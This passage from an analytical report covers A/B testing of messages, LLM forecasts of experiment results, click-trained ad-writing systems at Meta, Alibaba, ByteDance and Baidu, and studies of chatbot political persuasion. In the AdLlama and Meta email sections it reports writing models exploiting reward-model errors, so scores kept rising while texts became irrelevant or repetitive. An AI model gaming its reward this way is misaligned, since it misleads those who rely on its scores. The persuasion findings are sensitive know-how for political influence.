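This requires knowing μ and τ, which a company can estimate from its earlier tests. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews several ways to do so. One is to randomly split each past test into two smaller ones and check how well the first's results predict the second's. If every variant had the same number of viewers, shrinking doesn't change which one wins, but it gives the sender a more realistic estimate of what the winner will achieve.

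### An example with half a million people

The table applies the formula to an invented campaign with 500,000 test subjects, divided equally among the variants. The average advertisement moves vote choice by 0.85 percentage points and the spread τ is 0.34 points, both close to the figures for the 2020 presidential race. The measurement error is 50 / √(people per variant), because a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 50 points when opinion is evenly split.

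| Variants | People per variant | Error (s) | ρ | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect | Gain over an average variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 42% |
| 20 | 25,000 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.72 | 1.31 | 55% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.21 | 1.28 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.24 | 0.15 | 8.18 | 1.02 | 19% |

The winner's gain over an average advertisement peaks at around 20 variants. With 1,000, the winner looks nearly ten times as persuasive as the average but is only 19% better. Measuring 1,000 variants as precisely as the test measures five would take 100 million people and would raise the gain to about 118%.

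Half a million respondents would also cost $1.25 million at the $2.50 per person assumed in the earlier Senate example, far more than most campaigns can afford. With 18,000 respondents, the best number of variants would be five to seven, for a gain of about 18%. The same survey would achieve more in a race where advertisements have larger effects, because larger effects are easier to tell apart.

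The example assumes that the variants are independent draws from one bell curve, that writing them costs nothing, that the 500,000 excludes the control group, and that an advertisement's effect stays the same after the test. Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions for AI-written text, because a thousand rewordings of one message are likely to differ from each other less than advertisements by different campaigns do. If τ were half as large, the gain from 20 variants would fall from 55% to 18%, because the variants' effects would differ less and the same error would make the best ones harder to identify.

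Testing many variants is easier for a sender who only wants clicks or opens, because measuring them doesn't require a survey. The main email experiment by Lee and colleagues had 5.1 million recipients for 50 variants. Extra variants are therefore worth more to someone optimizing engagement than to someone optimizing votes, so a sender with a huge pool of drafts has a reason to use engagement as a proxy.

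### Getting more out of each test subject

Even very large companies run short of test subjects. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 2013 paper reporting that Google was dissatisfied with its traffic at 10 billion searches a month. One remedy is to use covariates, facts about each person that the sender knew before the test. A lifelong Democrat will probably support the Democratic candidate whichever advertisement she sees, so the sender learns little about the advertisement from her answer unless the analysis accounts for her party. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) describes promising results from using such data in online experiments.

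Covariates that explain a share R² of the differences between people's answers reduce s² to (1 − R²)s². At an R² of one half, the 500,000 people in the example give as much precision as a million would without covariates. The best number of variants rises to about 30 and the gain to about 64%. With 1,000 variants, the gain is still only 27%. Covariates will help less when they predict the outcome poorly, as may be the case when the outcome is a single click on a headline.

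A bandit algorithm uses the test audience more efficiently by showing weak variants to fewer people. Suppose the campaign shows 50 variants to 5,000 people each, then shows the ten best to another 25,000 people each. The total is still 500,000 people, but by a rough calculation the gain rises from 51% to about 64%.

Bandits don't always improve the final choice, though. Lee and colleagues simulated a test of 40 emails on 100,000 recipients, based on their own results. A fixed split and Thompson sampling both found an email that beat the best human-written one practically every time. Thompson sampling mainly reduced the number of opens lost during the test. Compared with sending everyone the best email, a fixed split lowered the open rate by an average of 44% of a typical human-written email's open rate. Thompson sampling cut this loss to 16%. The simulation treated the measured open rates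 as the true ones, which exaggerates the differences between emails and makes the best one easier to find. A bandit should matter more to the final choice when the differences are small and there are few test subjects.

### When a few variants are far better than the rest

Effects may follow a fat-tailed distribution instead of a bell curve. In a fat-tailed distribution, most effects are tiny but a few are enormous, and these outliers are far more common than under a bell curve. Azevedo and colleagues describe the tail with a number α, which measures how quickly outliers become rare. The chance that an effect exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α, so at α = 2, effects above 2x are a quarter as common as effects above x.

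They ask whether a company with a limited number of users should run a few large tests or many small ones, and find that the dividing line is α = 3. A simple argument explains why. Suppose a company tests each idea on m users and adopts only those whose measured effect is several standard errors above zero. The standard error shrinks with √m, so the company catches almost every outlier larger than some multiple of 1/√m. Adding up the value of all the effects beyond that point gives

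value of testing one idea ∝ m^((α − 1)/2)

At α = 2, the value of a test is proportional to √m. Halving the size of each test reduces its value by 29%, but the company can test twice as many ideas, so the total value rises by 41%. At α = 5, the value is proportional to m². Halving each test reduces its value by 75%, so the total value falls by half even with twice as many tests. The formula applies to small tests but not to very large ones, in which the outliers are already easy to see.

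Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which measured the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. They put α between 1 and 2, a very fat tail, and concluded that Bing's tests, with about 20 million users each, were larger than they needed to be. Bing could run 20% more experiments by no longer screening out ideas beforehand. They caution against applying the estimate to smaller or newer products.

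Fat tails also change how to correct for the winner's curse. With a bell curve, the sender shrinks every result by the same proportion. With a fat tail, the sender should shrink modest results heavily, because they are probably luck, and huge results only a little, because they are probably real. Bing should adopt a change that costs nothing to adopt if its measured gain is at least half a standard error above zero. If adopting the change costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.4 standard errors.

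A company like Bing can adopt every improvement it finds, while an advertiser usually runs one winner. But fat tails make a large pool of variants more valuable for the advertiser too. With a bell curve, going from 50 to 1,000 variants raises the winner's lead by 44%, even with perfect measurement. With a fat tail of α = 2, the best of 1,000 would typically be about 4.5 times as good as the best of 50.

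The effects of headlines may have fairly fat tails. For example, the headline about a superhero with a mental illness drew four times as many clicks as its rival. The effects in website tests may have fat tails too. Kohavi and colleagues cite a review of 1,001 experiments in which the median lift was 0.1% and the average was 2.1%, which suggests that a few very large results pulled up the average, though some of those may have been errors.

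Testing many variants is less promising for political advertisements. With 1,000 variants tested on 500 people each, the largest chance error in an advertisement's favor would be about 7 points, so an advertisement would need an effect well above that to stand out. The average and spread of effects in the 2020 presidential race can't rule out a rare outlier, but a campaign would be relying on one that nobody has documented.

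### Can a model replace the test?

If a model could predict test results, a sender could evaluate a million variants without showing any of them to a person. Ye and colleagues tried this kind of prediction on 17,681 of Upworthy's headline tests. The task was to pick the headline with the most clicks per view from all those tested for a story.

| Method | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.0% |
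| GPT-3.5, simply asked | 29.8% |
| GPT-4, simply asked | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, shown two solved examples | 40.0% |
| Linear regression on OpenAI's numerical summaries of the text | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on past tests | 46.9% |

GPT-4 did almost as well when the researchers deliberately gave it examples with incorrect answers, so it apparently learned little from the examples about what readers like. Human survey respondents did no better. When they saw pairs of headlines with significantly different results, they were not significantly better than chance at picking the catchier one.

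These models date from 2024, but the small model that Jung and An trained in 2026 was no better at picking the best of all the headlines for a story. Some headlines win by chance, and even a perfect judge of headlines would miss those winners.

Ye and colleagues then combined the two approaches in an algorithm called LOLA, which treats the model's prediction as the result of a small earlier test. A predicted click-through rate of 1% might count as 1,000 views with ten clicks. A bandit algorithm starts from these imaginary views and adds real ones, so readers' clicks gradually outweigh the prediction. In simulations on the Upworthy data with little traffic, LOLA brought 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test and 6% to 7% more than a bandit alone. The model alone did about as well as LOLA when traffic was low, but LOLA beat it by 4% to 5% when there was more traffic.

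In the campaign example, a model that predicts effects poorly can still help choose which variants to test. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects of 1,000 variants. Running its top-ranked variant without a test would gain about 39% over an average variant. Testing 20 randomly chosen variants on 500,000 people would gain 55%, and testing the model's 20 top-ranked variants instead would gain about 80%.

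How much extra variants add depends largely on whether a model can reach even that correlation on close rewordings of one message. In the email experiment at Meta, a ranking model trained on past tests gave first place to an email that finished 43rd of 50, and it ranked the actual winner 19th. A campaign that tested only the few emails the model ranked highest would have missed the winner.

Predictions look far better when the messages differ more. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and compared the simulated effects of 476 treatments with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Predictions stayed accurate for studies that were still unpublished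 when GPT-4's training data ended, so the training data can't explain the result.

But the 0.85 correlation is across treatments from many different studies, some with large effects and others with hardly any. Ranking twenty versions of one advertisement is harder. A closer parallel is the megastudy, a large experiment that compares many ways of achieving one goal. In a second archive, of 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of experts.

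Commenting on the final study, which appeared in *Nature*, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A campaign that relied on those estimates would overspend on advertising even if it chose the right message. He adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The researchers also found that GPT-4 could help identify which existing posts would most discourage people from getting a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such messages may still rank them.

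Results from real settings are also mixed. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with weaker predictions for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions (cases where the effect of one thing depends on another), which are the kind of effect tailoring relies on.

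### How accurate are simulated audiences?

A simulated audience goes further than a forecast by having AI models play individual readers, buyers or voters. The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that gave the models a great deal of information. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes simulations based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. People don't answer a survey exactly the same way twice, so the researchers compared the simulations with how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The simulations reproduced the answers 85% as accurately as the participants did.

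That test asked about general attitudes, which an interview may largely reveal, but predicting how someone will react to new content is a different task. *Persona-prompted LLM agents* found "modest but genuine" accuracy in predicting reactions to social media posts. Gupta (September 2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a new study in which digital twins, simulations of particular people, did not yet replicate those people's views.

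AI survey respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal, according to the Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). A sender who tested tailored messages on such simulated audiences would probably overestimate the benefit of tailoring. For example, if simulated renters and homeowners disagree more than real ones do, separate messages will look more necessary than they are.

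In conversations, the choice of simulator can change which persuader appears to be best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a claim with GPT-5 and stated their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their minds, while the others moved a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Language models that were only told to play the human side did not reproduce this pattern, and a naive persuader moved them too easily. On a 100-point scale of how human the conversations seemed, real people scored 80 and these models scored 64.7. A simulator that updated an explicit record of connected beliefs after each message scored 81.3. Another language model assigned the scores, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with people's actual changes of mind. Still, different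 simulators ranked the same AI persuaders differently, so at least some of those rankings must have been wrong.

Adding more simulated people does not solve this problem. In a survey of real people, individual quirks tend to cancel out, so the error s shrinks as the sample grows. Simulated people from one model share its errors. If the model overrates emotional appeals, a million simulated people will too. A sender who uses them to pick the best of 1,000 variants will tend to choose one whose score is inflated by the model's errors. This is the winner's curse again, except that a larger sample does not reduce the shared error.

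Training on real responses can make the simulations more accurate. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for new studies came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. The statistician Ben Recht is sceptical of simulated respondents in general, but in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) he sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast an outcome, which he distinguishes from measuring what people think. By that standard, predicting how many people will click is reasonable, since the sender can soon check the prediction against real clicks, but reporting what simulated voters "think" is much harder to defend.

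Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose keeping the human participants and using a model's predictions to make their answers more informative. In the simplest version, the analysis includes the model's prediction of each participant's answer as another covariate. A good prediction reduces the measurement error, much as knowing a voter's party does. Even if the predictions are useless and don't reduce the error, random assignment still protects the comparison between variants from the model's biases.

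## What happens when AI writes the variants and learns from the results?

A model that predicts which variant will win can also be used to train another model to write variants. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and TikTok's owner ByteDance have all built advertising systems this way and tested them on real users. Most of these tests measured clicks, and several compared one AI system with another, so they are better evidence of what feedback adds to AI writing than of how well AI writing sells.

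### How Meta trained a writer on clicks

Text Generation, a feature of Meta's advertising software, uses a language model to suggest other versions of an advertiser's short text. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, ignore them or run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often. The feature's first model, released in November 2023, was trained only to imitate a set of rewritten advertisements. Its successor, AdLlama, learned from clicks, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

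The team started with old advertisements for which people had written several texts. Each advertisement's image, title and target audience stayed the same across its texts, so the team could attribute a difference in clicks to the wording. They kept texts with at least 2,000 views, paired them, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair as preferred. This produced about 7 million pairs.

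Next, the team used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two sides:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded winners as closely as possible.

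The finished reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, partly because the recorded winner is often not the better text. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the better one will win only about 71% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often seem wrong.

In the last step, AdLlama wrote texts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and reward, made high-scoring texts more likely. The algorithm maximized

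score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far AdLlama's writing has moved from that of the model it started as, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. The drift penalty keeps the writing close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The team added the length penalty because AdLlama tended to write texts that were too long.

Even with both penalties, too much training made the advertisements irrelevant or repetitive while their scores kept rising. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which the writing model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. This resembles the winner's curse, because searching for the highest score finds texts that the reward model overrates as well as texts that people like. The team decided when to stop training by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings.

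### What the AdLlama test measured

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. AdLlama raised the average click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a lift of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the lift runs from less than 1% to about 13%. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for differences between advertisers also gives a lift of about 13%.

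Advertisers with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 variants each, 18.5% more than the 16.8 in the other group. The number of advertisements stayed about the same, so each one had more versions. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But it also gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the additional clicks may have come from better selection instead of better writing, and the test can't separate the two effects.

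It also can't show whether AdLlama writes better than people do, because the control group used AI too. AdLlama learned from results in a single round, using past clicks on texts written by people, and never from the performance of its own advertisements. An advertiser also had to select each text before it could run.

The team would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases are rare, so the signal would have been much noisier. A lift from 3.1% to 3.3% is two more clicks per thousand views. How many of those clicks led to a sale is unknown, and the earlier experiments at Facebook suggest that the lift in sales would be smaller.

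### Writing many variants and testing the best

The Meta system that Lee and colleagues describe writes drafts using an off-the-shelf language model with no special training. The system uses what it learns from past results to decide which drafts are worth testing.

A person first writes an email. The language model writes five alternatives, and a small ranking model, trained on the same advertiser's past A/B tests, orders them. The language model then uses this ranking to list what seems to make the top drafts better, and writes five more. The ranking model orders all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer. The system runs this process many times in parallel. The approved emails then enter a live test, which splits the first batch of recipients equally among them and uses Thompson sampling to assign later recipients.

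The main test sent 40 AI-refined emails and 10 written by people to a total of 5.1 million recipients. The six most successful emails were all AI-refined, and the best of them had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human-written one. Two smaller tests had similar results. In a push-notification campaign with 10 AI-refined messages and three human-written ones, the best AI-refined message beat the best human-written one by 46.7%. In another email campaign, with 25 AI-refined emails and seven human-written ones, the difference was 36.2%.

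The AI had more attempts in every test, and the best of a larger group is usually better. Even if the AI and human emails in the main test had been equally good, the top six would all have been AI emails about one time in four.

The size of the lead is much harder to explain this way. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation based on their results, and its figures imply that the best human email did only about 2% better than the average human one. Thirty more emails from the same writers would therefore probably not have included one that did 45% better. Luck in the measurement can't explain the lead either, because each email went to tens of thousands of people before the test began to shift traffic.

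The AI emails were more uneven. At least half of them did no better than the average human email, and by the same simulation figures, the 30 that the ranker rated highest beat the average human email by only about 5% on average. A company that sent an AI-refined email picked at random would have gained little or nothing. Nearly all the benefit came from a few exceptional emails, and the company had to run a large test to identify them.

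It is unclear how much the ranker helped. As the previous section noted, the email it rated highest finished 43rd of 50. None of the six AI emails that beat the best human one was in its top ten. Five were in its top 30, but 30 emails picked at random would include at least five of the six about one time in five. The ranker may have been more useful earlier, by weeding out poor drafts before the test. To find out, Meta would have had to include AI emails written without the ranker's help.

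The best evidence for the ranker comes from an offline check that scored the drafts with a second ranker, trained on separate experiments. After one round of refinement, drafts scored 0.36 points higher than the first drafts, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 59% chance of beating a first draft. The advantage fell to 0.22 points after two rounds and 0.16 after three. Scores from the ranker that had guided the writing showed no such decline after the second round. As with AdLlama, the writer had started to optimize for its own ranker's scores at the expense of real quality, so Meta used a single round of refinement.

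Lee and colleagues did not report sales, which arrive later and are noisier than opens. People decide whether to open an email before reading it, so a 45% lead in opens may lead to a much smaller lead in purchases, or none.

### How much feedback improves the average text

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, compared AI-written product titles with human ones. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. First, a model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating the style of titles that had done well. The platform then showed these titles and the original human ones to 5% of its traffic for two weeks. Whenever an AI title got a higher click-through rate than the human title for the same product, the two became a preference pair.

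Alibaba then trained the writer on about 500,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. For each pair, DPO makes the writer more likely to produce the winning title and less likely to produce the losing one, relative to the model it started as. Alibaba also gave more weight to the more informative pairs:

weight = gain × confidence

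The gain depends on how far the AI title beat the human one, compared with the largest win for that product. To measure confidence, Alibaba also ran the test on a parallel group of users with identical settings. Confidence is 1 if the same title won in both groups and 0.5 otherwise. For example, a title that won by half as much as the product's best title has a gain of 1.25 (half of a scaling factor of 2.5). Losing in the parallel group halves its weight to 0.625.

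The next test covered a million other products. Each method wrote one title per product, which competed with the human title for two weeks.

| Method | Products where the AI title won | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no training | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating a successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Training on the winning titles only | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.5% |
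| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.8% |

Without feedback, the AI titles did worse than the human ones. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better at this stage. Imitating successful titles removed most of the loss, and training on feedback then turned the remaining 0.6% loss into a 4.8% gain.

When Alibaba introduced the trained title-writing model across its whole platform in late 2024, the gains shrank to 1.1% for clicks and 1.0% for revenue per thousand showings. The titles may have lost their novelty after the first weeks, or the method may have worked less well on a wider range of products. A gain of 1% is too small for a shopper to notice but still valuable to a company of Alibaba's size.

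Alibaba's much smaller gains aren't directly comparable to Meta's 45%, because Meta tested 40 emails on a large audience and measured the best one, while Alibaba measured the average title, which ran without a test of its own. A company with millions of products can't run a test like Meta's for each one, so its gains from AI writing depend mostly on how well the average AI-written text performs.

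Chen and colleagues also found that when they drew more titles from an untrained model, the titles became more alike and the share that beat the human title fell from 41% to about 26%. When the model instead imitated a different successful title each time, the share stayed near 50%.

### Cleaner feedback for video

ByteDance has extended the approach to video advertisements on TikTok. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks at a product's description and existing footage, chooses a strategy (such as recutting old clips or generating new ones), and writes detailed instructions for video-generation and editing software.

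To avoid divergent delivery, TikTok set aside a pool of traffic in which its usual algorithm didn't choose who saw what. The system made 12 videos for each product, and TikTok showed them at random until each had at least 1,000 views. Only the most and least clicked of the 12 became a training pair for the reward model.

Pairing only the most and least clicked videos gives TikTok fewer pairs, but a smaller share of them are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of viewers click on a typical video and that the true click rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. After 1,000 views each, the better of two randomly chosen videos will be ahead only about 64% of the time. If TikTok instead compares the most and least clicked of 12 videos, the one with more clicks will really be better about 84% of the time.

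A second reward model, trained on human judgments, gives lower scores to clickbait and visual glitches, which training on clicks alone might encourage. In a live A/B test, training on feedback raised the click-through rate by 2.7% and the conversion rate by 2.6%. As with AdLlama, the baseline was an earlier version of the same AI system.

### Do AI-made advertisements sell more?

The best sales data come from a large online retailer that ships to more than 100 countries. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses randomized experiments the company ran in 2023 and 2024, three of which tested marketing text.

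The largest experiment involved push messages to 13.7 million people. Staff wrote about 2,000 different messages for the control group, while AI produced nearly 2.7 million for the treatment group. On the day analysed, sales were 1.6% higher in the treatment group, but the 95% interval runs from about −5% to +8%. The share of people who bought something was also 3% higher in the treatment group, a statistically significant difference but only about five additional buyers per 100,000 people. The effect of the AI messages may have been larger, because only about 40% of the treatment group received them.

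Sales were 4.5% lower with AI-written titles for Google advertisements than with the sellers' own titles, though the difference was not statistically significant. The company had not adapted its model to advertising, and Fang and colleagues suggest that the model left out words that shoppers search for. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by a statistically significant 2.1%, or about one cent per person. But nearly half of the products that the company sells itself, instead of through outside sellers, previously had little or no text, so the test partly compared having a description with having none.

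Return rates fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and by 11.4% for the push messages, whereas misleading text might be expected to increase returns. These experiments used language models from 2023 and 2024, and today's models would probably write better text.

The main evidence on how AI-made images affect sales comes from a ban on them. In late 2023, Zomato and Swiggy, India's two largest food delivery platforms, both introduced tools that let restaurants generate pictures of their dishes. Zomato banned AI dish images in August 2024 after customers complained that they were misleading, while Swiggy kept allowing them. Dai, Li and Telang (2026) found in *Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes* that after the ban, orders at Zomato's restaurants rose by 10.4% and revenue by 9.3% relative to Swiggy's.

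Nobody randomly assigned the ban, and these figures probably overstate its effect on total demand. The two companies compete for the same customers, so each order that moves from Swiggy to Zomato widens the gap between them by two. If they started with equal numbers of orders and 5% of Swiggy's moved to Zomato, Zomato would be about 10.5% ahead without anyone ordering more food. The ban also got a lot of publicity, which may have attracted customers by itself.

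However, the images probably did matter. The gap was largest in comparisons with Swiggy restaurants whose pictures looked most AI-generated. It largely disappeared in comparisons with those that used the same pictures on both platforms, because Zomato's ban made those pictures less likely to be AI-generated.

Studies of clicks also suggest that people dislike images that look artificial. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) analysed ads from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. Overall, AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human-made ones. But when the researchers compared ads from the same campaign that started on the same day, the difference disappeared. AI images did better than human-made ones only when they did not look AI-made. People thought more than 45% of the AI images were definitely or probably human-made, even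 though the images came from Stable Diffusion 2, a model released in 2022.

Personalized video had a much larger effect on clicks. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) summarizes a randomized experiment by Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor with 21,328 customers of an Indian retailer. Some received a WhatsApp video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted them by name and suggested a product based on their past purchases. Their click-through rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than for a generic video and 9.4 points higher than for a personalized image. The experiment measured clicks, and each customer received only one advertisement, so surprise may explain some of the effect. The marketing team also controlled the wording, so the experiment is better evidence about low-cost production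 than about AI persuasion. The researchers roughly estimate that 100,000 such videos would cost $220,000 with AI and $12 million without it.

### How far the loop has closed

Some commercial systems now come close to a closed loop. In *Interactor*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one that Baidu, the Chinese search company, has used since late May 2026 to write descriptions for search advertisements. It serves over 140,000 advertisers. One model drafts a description, and others check whether it contains information relevant to the search and whether the advertiser's web page supports its claims. The first model then revises the text using their explanations of any problems.

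The writing model's training reward combines these two checks with a predicted click-through rate. Every day, Baidu updates the prediction model with new data on what users clicked. Frequent updates could help a great deal, given how much the appeal of a type of headline shifted from month to month at Upworthy. The checks don't seem to reduce clicks much. In an offline comparison with a model that wrote its text in one pass, revision raised the score for consistency with the advertiser's page from 0.73 to 0.87, while the predicted click-through rate stayed at about 12%.

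A loop that learned from purchases would be closer to what advertisers want. *RELATE* (2026) describes a text generator whose reward includes the conversion rate, although this feedback is sparse and slow to arrive. *NextAds* (2026) proposes that AI create and revise video advertisements at the moment of showing them, instead of choosing from a finished pool. This design for a future system still includes checks on each video before anyone sees it.

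Human review limits how quickly such systems can expand. Amazon uses a language model to write search advertisements that link to its products. Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* that these advertisements got up to 9% more clicks than Amazon's standard templates. Reviewers read 150,000 of the AI texts and rejected 2.8%, mostly because they were irrelevant or too specific. About one rejection in seven was for an exaggerated claim. An early version responded to the search term "Stanley Cup" with an advertisement about ice hockey, when shoppers were looking for a popular brand of water bottle.

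If the 2.8% rejection rate applied to the 2.7 million push messages in the retail experiment, about 75,000 of them would be unfit to send. No marketing department could read all 2.7 million, so Amazon built an automated reviewer, which agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time. But people accept about 97% of texts, so a reviewer that approved everything would agree with them more often. The share of bad texts that the reviewer catches would be a more useful measure. Liu and colleagues still want people to set the standards and approve changes to them.

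### What a political campaign could copy

Fundraising emails are well suited to these methods because results arrive quickly and a campaign that has tested its emails for years already has the data to train a ranker. The differences between versions can also be very large, as the Obama campaign found with its subject lines in 2012. A generate-and-test system like Meta's could probably substantially raise the open rate of a large campaign's emails. It would be less useful to a small campaign, which has fewer past tests to learn from and fewer recipients to test new emails on, making the rare outstanding email harder to find.

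Training a model to write advertisements that change votes is much harder, because the campaign would have to rely on surveys, which provide far less data. The Swayable archive from 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements in 146 experiments, would yield on the order of a thousand preference pairs, whereas AdLlama's reward model was trained on 7 million.

The survey pairs would also be less reliable. In the earlier example based on the 2020 presidential race, if 500 people see each advertisement, the one that scores higher in the survey will be the more persuasive one only about 55% of the time. A reward model trained on a thousand such pairs would learn very little. Pooling surveys from many campaigns would help, and Swayable's archive has presumably grown since 2020. But the features that made an advertisement persuasive in 2018 did not predict success in 2020.

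A campaign could instead use a writing tool from an advertising platform, which has plenty of data. But a tool like AdLlama is trained to get clicks, and many of the people who click on a political advertisement already support the candidate.

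## Is AI conversation more persuasive than a campaign advertisement?

Advertising platforms train their writing tools on clicks. Researchers have trained chatbots on how far people's opinions moved, which is closer to what a campaign wants. In survey experiments, recent chatbots change opinions more than campaign videos do. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to several minutes of conversation, which few people do outside surveys.

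### What a conversation adds

A chatbot can ask why someone disagrees and respond to the answer. The makers of an advertisement have to guess, and a 30-second slot leaves them no time to address an objection that only some viewers hold. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The participant objected that people who had followed the legal route should come first. The chatbot replied that many of these students have no legal route, because they need an employer to sponsor them for specialized skills and can't get those skills without college.

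A conversation also lasts longer and contains more information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o while others talked with the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 percentage points further than the message, or 41% more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. The conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average, so the difference may come from answering objections, from saying more, or from both.

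*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. The models moved opinions by about 14 points, while top competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, so most of its lead came from writing more. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its replies.

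### Larger models and better training

Research in 2024 suggested that AI persuasion might soon level off. For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on US political issues and tested the messages on about 26,000 Americans. A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. The two leading models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters, which was probably less than a fortieth of their size. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they were better at writing coherently and staying on topic, and the leading models already did both perfectly.

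That study covered single written messages by models without persuasion training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* also tested conversation and persuasion training, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes to the chatbot added to its persuasive effect.

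| Change to the chatbot | Additional effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Open models imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
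| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models still tended to be more persuasive, but the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by twice as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would add. Among commercial models, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are probably much larger. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant evidently matters a great deal, though OpenAI has not published what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. Using personal data to tailor the conversation added little, as in most tests of tailored written messages.

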